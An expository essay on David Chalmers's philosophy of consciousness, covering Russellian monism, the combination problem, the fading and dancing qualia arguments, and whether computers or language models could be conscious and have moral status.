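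As Goff argued in his reply to Carroll, experience can then be a cause without any change to the equations of physics. The cook's pain can move her hand even though the chain of physical causes has no gaps.

Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, also calls the view dual-aspect monism, because it holds that reality consists of one kind of stuff with two complementary aspects. On the panpsychist version, even an electron has some very simple experience. Another version avoids conscious electrons by positing protophenomenal properties, which make up experience only in combination, but nobody has any positive idea of what such properties are like.

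The argument for Russellian monism is suggestive but not strong. Some philosophers see no problem with a world of pure structure, with no intrinsic nature underlying it. Chalmers replied in 2002 that the view needs only the possibility of an underlying nature. That makes the view coherent but doesn't show that it is likely. And if experience is the only intrinsic property we know, that may be because we can know so few. The main attraction of Russellian monism is that it keeps both causal closure and a causal role for experience. Neither interactionism nor epiphenomenalism keeps both.

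### The combination problem

The cook's brain contains an enormous number of particles, but she has a single experience that includes the pain in her hand, the sight of the pan and the sound of the kitchen. If each particle has a tiny experience, how do those experiences combine into hers? William Seager named this the combination problem, and William James raised a version of it in 1890. James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence, and pointed out that however hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence.

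Chalmers pointed out that a person's experience is unified, bounded and often smooth, as when someone sees an even patch of blue. One would expect many microscopic experiences together to be more like a jagged collection of separate spikes. We know how small physical things make up large ones through their arrangement and interactions, but we have no comparable principles for experience. In 2002 he called this easily the most serious problem for the view.

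How hard the problem is depends partly on what unifies an experience. Mørch describes two options. A subject might be distinct from its experiences and hold them together, or it might be nothing more than experiences joined into a whole. On the first option, panpsychists must explain how many small subjects make a large one. On the second, they only have to explain how experiences join. That seems easier, but they still need to say why the experiences in the cook's brain join together and those in the cook and her pan do not.

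Chalmers argues that the cook's pain would be epiphenomenal again if it were the inner nature of her brain state as a whole and did not consist of anything smaller. If the microphysical world is closed, the particles and their inner natures are already enough to move her hand, so an additional nature that belonged only to the whole brain would have no effect. Giving the whole brain causal powers of its own would make closure false and the view a form of interactionism. The cook's pain can therefore have effects through the particles only if their experiences make up her pain.

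Interactionists do not have this problem, since they can say that a person's experience is one thing from the start. In 1997 Chalmers suggested that this might be the greatest virtue of quantum interactionism. He added that the view would then face the puzzle of why a single element of the causal network should have a nature as rich as a person's whole experience.

### Does explanatory irrelevance return?

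A critic can also use the subtraction argument against Russellian monism. If we took away the experiential nature of the particles in the cook's brain but left all their relations in place, she would still pull her hand away and say "That hurts," and the physicist's explanation would be the same. Carroll's example of an iron table is similar, because a wooden one would hold up the coffee cup just as well.

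Chalmers replied in 1996 that someone who imagines a zombie world replaces the causes rather than removing them, because something must stand in the relations. On this view, experience does the causing in our world, even if something of a different nature does it in the zombie world.

The Russellian monist's reply protects the claim that experience causes behaviour, but experience is still irrelevant to explaining behaviour, as Chalmers accepts. It is also doubtful that the view gives pain the kind of causal role people want it to have. The laws of physics would be the same whatever natures lay behind them, so it is still unclear why the nature behind withdrawal should be pain rather than pleasure. A Russellian monist could add Mørch's claim about the powers of pain, but would then have to explain how those powers fit the laws that particles follow, which brings back the combination problem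 in another form.

Russellian monism and interactionism can both say that experience is a cause, and on the simplest versions of both, an explanation of behaviour can leave experience out. The choice between them depends less on this than on whether physics has gaps and whether small experiences can combine.

### How Chalmers's view has changed

Chalmers wrote in 1996 that he had spent years hoping for a materialist theory and had given up reluctantly. He presented naturalistic dualism as the only tenable option and said that interactionism had "fatal conceptual problems", chiefly the subtraction argument. He was most drawn to Russell's way of giving experience a causal role. Closer to Truth's *Chalmers's Panpsychism* describes his early interest in panpsychism as tentative, and he raised it within his dualism rather than as a replacement for it.

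By 1997 Chalmers no longer treated the subtraction argument as fatal. He listed epiphenomenalist, interactionist and Russellian versions of his position and called the choice between them wide open, although he thought the Russellian version was clearly the most attractive if someone could solve the combination problem. He said he had accepted causal closure because denying it would mean going "a long way out on a limb". He also joked that he leaned toward Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics on most days of the week, toward collapse on about two days, and toward Bohm's interpretation on Sundays.

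In 2002 Chalmers withdrew much of his argument from physics against interactionism. He now treated the three versions as separate views, each with some promise, and did not say that he held any of them.

Chalmers then worked on both views that give experience a causal role. His website's *Site map* lists a 2013 talk on consciousness and collapse, papers on panpsychism from 2013 and 2017, and a 2017 paper on idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. The realizationism he favoured in 2018 is compatible with either interactionism or Russellian monism.

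In the 2021 paper, Chalmers and McQueen say that they are "exploring" collapse models "rather than endorsing them", and that they both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation, in which there are no collapses for consciousness to cause. They describe their results as mixed. Still, Chalmers now regarded interactionism, which he had dismissed in a few pages in 1996, as a research programme that experiments could support or refute.

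In an undated interview that Mind Matters transcribed, Chalmers distinguishes reductionism from property dualism and from substance dualism, which adds a fundamental self. He says he divides his credence among these views. In *How Dave Chalmers Invented the "Hard Problem"*, Horgan reports that Chalmers suspects people who agreed on a final scientific theory of consciousness would still argue about materialism and dualism, much as physicists who use the same quantum mechanics disagree about what it means.

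## Which systems would be conscious under the linking laws

If experience depends on the brain through laws of nature, those laws also determine which other systems have experiences. In 1996 Chalmers proposed two principles that he thought these laws would have to satisfy. He also suggested, more speculatively, a basic law that might explain both principles. All three concern what our laws of nature allow. He thinks each could conceivably be false, just as zombies are conceivable, so he can defend them without weakening his argument against physicalism.

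### The structure of experience

Chalmers links experience with awareness, meaning the availability of information for report and control. He also holds that the two share a structure, which he calls the principle of structural coherence. Colour is the clearest case. The retina has three kinds of cone cell, and the visual system converts their signals into positions on three scales, roughly red to green, yellow to blue and dark to light. Colour experiences also vary along three dimensions. A person can say that one shade looks darker than another, so her brain must represent that relation in a form that can affect her speech.

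A researcher who accepts the principle can therefore work out the structure of someone's experience from how her brain processes information. But he cannot work out what her experiences are like in themselves, because two people whose colour experiences were inverted relative to each other would have experiences with the same structure.

People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often guess correctly what is there. Some philosophers infer that visual processing can perform its function without experience, which would make blindsight a counterexample. Chalmers replies that these patients lack the usual direct access to the information and cannot use it to guide their behaviour in the usual way. This difference made researchers suspect that the experience was missing.

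The link with awareness also suggests that many animals are conscious. A dog has information about a fire hydrant and uses it to decide where to go, so the dog probably has a visual experience of the hydrant. Chalmers thinks the same is arguably true of mice and even flies. For much simpler creatures, awareness becomes too vague a concept to determine whether they are conscious.

### Organisational invariance

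A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. A description of it includes the parts, the states each part can be in, how each part's next state depends on the present states of the others and on outside inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on the parts' states. The description omits what the parts are made of.

According to the principle of organisational invariance, any system that shares a conscious being's fine-grained organisation and state has exactly the same experiences. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. For human beings, Chalmers usually describes this organisation at the level of neurons.

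Reductive functionalists accept the principle too, but Chalmers accepts it only as a law of nature, and he calls this position nonreductive functionalism.

Many people think consciousness requires living cells. Chalmers suspects they rightly feel that organisation alone cannot explain experience, and then assume that some further physical ingredient must. He thinks biology explains experience no better than organisation does, so psychophysical laws are needed either way. Those laws would be more complicated if they applied only to things made of cells.

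The philosopher Ned Block tried to refute functionalism by imagining that each person in China plays the role of one neuron and communicates with the others by radio. It seems absurd that the whole nation would then have a conscious experience. Chalmers answers that it is just as surprising that a lump of grey matter has one. If we shrank the population to the size of a head and sped it up about a million times, it would look much like a brain with tiny people in place of neurons.

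A national economy is also unlikely to acquire the right organisation by accident, though critics have worried that it might. A system of a billion parts with ten states each has 10 to the power of a billion possible overall states, and each would have to lead reliably to the right successor. These replies make Block's example less troubling, but they give no positive reason to think the nation would be conscious.

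### Fading qualia

Chalmers argues for invariance with two thought experiments, which also appear in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). In each, he assumes that invariance is false and derives a consequence he finds incredible.

Suppose that a robot has silicon chips in place of neurons, and that it shares a man's functional organisation but has no experiences. Surgeons could then turn the man into a copy of the robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to the same electrical and chemical signals and send out the same ones. At the start he is at a basketball game, with vivid experiences of red and yellow uniforms, shouting fans and a throbbing headache. By the end he feels nothing, though his behaviour, including everything he says, has stayed the same throughout.

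If his experience vanished all at once, replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, would wipe out a whole field of experience, and no known fundamental law of nature has a break of that sort. If it faded gradually, then halfway through, the uniforms would look pale pink to him and the crowd would sound like a distant rumble, yet he would complain about the noise and say that the red was dazzling. He would be conscious and reason as well as ever, but he would be wrong about nearly everything he experienced. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that the man's experience would not fade, and that the robot is conscious too.

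Experience does fade in ordinary life, for instance when someone falls asleep, but their abilities and judgments change too. A harder case for Chalmers is blindness denial, in which people who have lost their sight insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' ability to form beliefs is impaired, while the man at the basketball game is functioning normally.

John Searle imagined that the patient would notice he was going blind and want to cry out, but would hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head would produce this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons work as before and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done.

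Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, regards the argument as perhaps the strongest for the view that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of. Mogensen thinks one can resist it by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity has a certain holistic structure. If the boundaries are vague, there might be a stretch of the series in which the man is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, so replacing any particular neuron would not have to end his experience.

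This reply seems better suited to physicalists than to naturalistic dualists. There may be no fact about exactly when a man becomes bald, because baldness is only a matter of how much hair he has. Chalmers finds it much less plausible that there could be no fact about whether someone is conscious, especially if facts about experience do not consist in more basic facts.

### Dancing qualia

The fading argument does not show that the robot's experiences are the same as the man's. The robot might have blue experiences where the man has red ones. The systems in between could then have intermediate colour experiences, and they would not be wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were.

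To rule this out, Chalmers divides the series into ten steps, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue, so at least one step must change the experience enough that a person who had both versions would notice. The systems before and after this step differ only in that one has a silicon circuit where the other has neurons.

Now suppose that surgeons give the system before the step a copy of that silicon circuit as a backup, with a switch that connects either the neurons or the chips to the rest of the brain. For simplicity, suppose that an apple on the desk looks red to the subject when the neurons are connected and blue when the chips are. If someone keeps flipping the switch, the two colours will "dance" before her eyes. But the circuits do exactly the same job, so she will not notice anything, gasp or even lose her train of thought.

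Chalmers thinks this is much harder to accept than fading, because the change is sudden and she is looking straight at the apple. He also points out that the molecules in our neurons are replaced all the time while the neurons keep doing the same job. If a change of material could alter experience in this way, our own experiences might be switching back and forth now without our noticing.

Chalmers acknowledges that the argument has some gaps. It does not rule out very slight differences in shade, or differences at the edge of the visual field where the subject is not attending. Experiments in the 1990s showed that people can miss large changes in a picture when they are not concentrating on the part that changes. A surgeon also cannot swap in a circuit that runs much more slowly than the rest of the brain, so the colours might depend on speed. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for the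 laws of nature to allow inversion only in such cases.

### How much does failing to notice show?

Both arguments assume that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in her experience. A naturalistic dualist may not be entitled to this premise. Judgments, in Chalmers's sense, are functional states, and the surgery leaves every functional state as it would have been without it. The theory therefore predicts that the subject will judge that nothing has changed, whatever happens to her experience.

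Suppose we extend the pain law in the model with three laws to silicon, so that Burn always comes with pain. A rival law pairs Burn with pain in a brain made of neurons but with a faint tingle in one that is half silicon. Under either law, a cook with a half-silicon brain goes from Contact to Burn to Response and says "That hurts." Her words are equally probable under both laws, so we cannot use them to choose between the laws.

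Chalmers nonetheless suggests that if someone performed the switching experiment on him, he would report a constant shade of red, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. The second claim seems wrong, because he would give the same report even if his experience had changed with each switch. The report would count as evidence only if we already assumed that such reports remain accurate when chips replace neurons.

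If an experience can be part of a belief about it, the man at the basketball game might not be entirely mistaken. When he talks about his "red experience", he may be referring to the pale pink one he is having. But Chalmers notes that this would not correct his judgments about distinctions. The man says he sees many shades of red when he may be experiencing only one.

Chalmers answers the larger problem by treating the premise as an empirical regularity, one of the most familiar facts about consciousness. In every case we know of, conscious people who are thinking clearly can form reasonably accurate judgments about their experiences. He allows that the robot might be completely wrong about itself if it had no experiences, since there would be no conscious subject to be mistaken, but it is harder to believe this of someone who is conscious and rational. We also rely on the premise whenever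 we dismiss the idea that our own experiences are switching back and forth without our noticing.

The meta-problem gives Chalmers a further reason to expect judgments and experiences to correspond. If the processes that make people judge that they are conscious are also the basis of consciousness, a silicon brain that produces those judgments in the same way should also produce the experiences.

This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the thought experiments less important than they seem. All the familiar cases involve brains made of neurons, and someone who thinks that biology matters can accept the regularity for brains while doubting that it extends to chips. The arguments do show that she has to accept that there could be rational, conscious people who were hopelessly wrong about their own experiences. The positive case for invariance still depends mainly on the idea that laws are simpler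 without a special clause for living cells.

### Information and very simple systems

Neither structural coherence nor organisational invariance is likely to be a basic law. Structural coherence relies on the vague notion of awareness, and it would be odd for a basic law to depend on anything as complicated as the organisation of a brain. Chalmers looks for something simpler in the concept of information, which he adapts from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. In this sense, a state carries information because it is one of several possible states, even if it doesn't represent anything.

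A light switch can sit in countless positions, but the light it controls is either on or off, so the switch has only two information states, "up" and "down". A dimmer has a continuous range of states. Colour experiences also form a three-dimensional space of possibilities, and the states of the visual cortex that underlie them form a space with the same structure.

Chalmers suggests that information, or at least some of it, has both a physical and an experiential aspect. This would help explain why experience and awareness have the same structure. It also fits invariance, because two systems with the same fine-grained organisation carry the same information.

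The difficulty is that information is everywhere. A thermostat has three information states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action. If all information has an experiential aspect, there is something it is like to be a thermostat. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously. He thinks mice are conscious, and he finds no obvious point at which experience would stop as he considers fish, slugs and simpler systems. A thermostat would have at most three experiences, with no thoughts or sense of self. Even a rock would contain systems with some simple experience.

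But perhaps we can't find a stopping point only because we know so little about the laws. Another problem with an unrestricted principle is that a human brain contains many overlapping systems that carry information, so a single head might contain many slightly different subjects. Chalmers considered limiting the principle, for example to information that the system amplifies so that it has large effects. He was much more confident of naturalistic dualism than of panpsychism, and he thought that the key to a fundamental theory probably lay elsewhere.

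### Could a computer be conscious?

Chalmers argued in 1996 that running the right program would be enough for a rich conscious life like our own, and his case does not depend on thermostats being conscious. Saying that experience arises from physical systems by laws of nature leaves open which systems those are, and he sees no clear reason why computers should be worse candidates than brains. Many others who think that consciousness is irreducible have assumed that no computer could have it.

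Programs are abstract, so the argument first needs an account of what it takes for a physical machine to run one. Chalmers represents the state of a computation as a list,

(S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ),

with rules that determine how each element changes, given the present list and any inputs. A machine implements the computation if separate parts of the machine correspond to the elements, and the states of those parts reliably cause one another to change as the rules require. This is almost the same as having a certain functional organisation.

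Suppose a programmer describes the cook's brain with one element for each neuron. Any computer that implements the description has the same organisation as her brain and, if invariance is true, the same experiences.

Searle's best-known objection is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a program by hand, writing symbols on slips of paper, and his answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. He still does not understand Chinese, so running the program does not seem to be enough for understanding.

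Chalmers replies with another series of small changes. Tiny demons replace a Chinese speaker's neurons, each doing the work of one neuron. The demons then gradually take over one another's work, keeping notes on slips of paper, until a single demon runs around the skull updating billions of slips. The organisation has stayed the same, so if experience can neither fade nor dance, the final system has a Chinese speaker's experiences. They belong to the system of slips and not to the demon, who only helps the slips affect one another. The reply is ingenious, but it is only as strong as the fading and dancing arguments.

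Searle also objected that a simulation is not the real thing, since a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. But wetness depends on water, while if invariance is true, experience depends only on organisation, which an accurate enough simulation of a brain would have.

The argument assumes that the relevant organisation of the brain has a finite number of parts and states. It applies directly only to programs that reproduce the organisation of a conscious being, which current AI systems are not designed to do. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) suggested a probability of under 10% that the language models of that time were conscious. He thought a probability of 25% or more was reasonable for conscious successors within a decade, but warned against taking the figures too seriously.

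### If consciousness affects physical dynamics

Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig reach the opposite conclusion about computers in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a system is conscious, its consciousness makes a difference to how its physical states change over time.
2. AI systems run on processors that engineers have designed and tested to follow fixed computational rules, and to prevent or suppress any departure from them.
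3. So consciousness makes no difference to how the states of AI systems change.
4. So AI systems are not conscious.

Anyone who accepts causal closure in the sense Chalmers needs will reject the first premise. A naturalistic dualist can therefore agree that a chip does exactly what its designers intended and still hold that it is conscious. Russellian monists can say the same, because they think experience has causal effects without changing the equations of physics.

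Kleiner and Ludwig's argument applies more strongly to interactionists, though some of them can also avoid its conclusion. Engineers check that a processor produces the right ones and zeros, but consciousness might affect the processor without changing them. On the model that Chalmers and McQueen explored, for instance, consciousness might collapse small quantum superpositions in a chip without altering the result of any calculation. The argument is strongest against the view that experience has to change what a system does at the level engineers control.

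Even on that view, a computer might be able to imitate a brain perfectly. If pain influenced the cook's neurons according to computable rules, a programmer could include those rules in the simulation. The computer would then have the same pattern of physical states as her brain, so it would feel pain according to the principle of organisational invariance. Kleiner and Ludwig's argument implies that it would feel nothing, because experience would have no effect on how its processors produced each state.

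### Moral status

On one common view, a being matters morally for its own sake only if it has experiences. If that view is right, it could matter a great deal in practice which machines are conscious. Mogensen cites the possibility that digital minds could have far greater capacities for well-being and suffering than humans do.

We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a machine is conscious. Our laws of nature may rule out a zombie twin of the cook but could allow an unconscious machine that behaves as she does and works quite differently inside. Block imagined a machine that looks up its response to every possible series of inputs in a gigantic table. Chalmers finds it plausible that such a machine would not be conscious. Invariance does not imply that it would be, because it does not share a person's organisation.

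Some experiences may not give a being interests. If a thermostat has three simple experiences, none of them has to be pleasant or unpleasant, and it is hard to see how anything could go well or badly for it.

A machine's internal organisation is better evidence of whether it is conscious than its behaviour, but an examiner would still need to know the psychophysical laws. A silicon duplicate of the cook's brain would beg the experimenter to stop burning it whether or not it suffered. If organisational invariance is true, the duplicate would suffer as she does, and burning it would be as wrong as burning her. If experience requires living cells, it would feel nothing, or something quite different.
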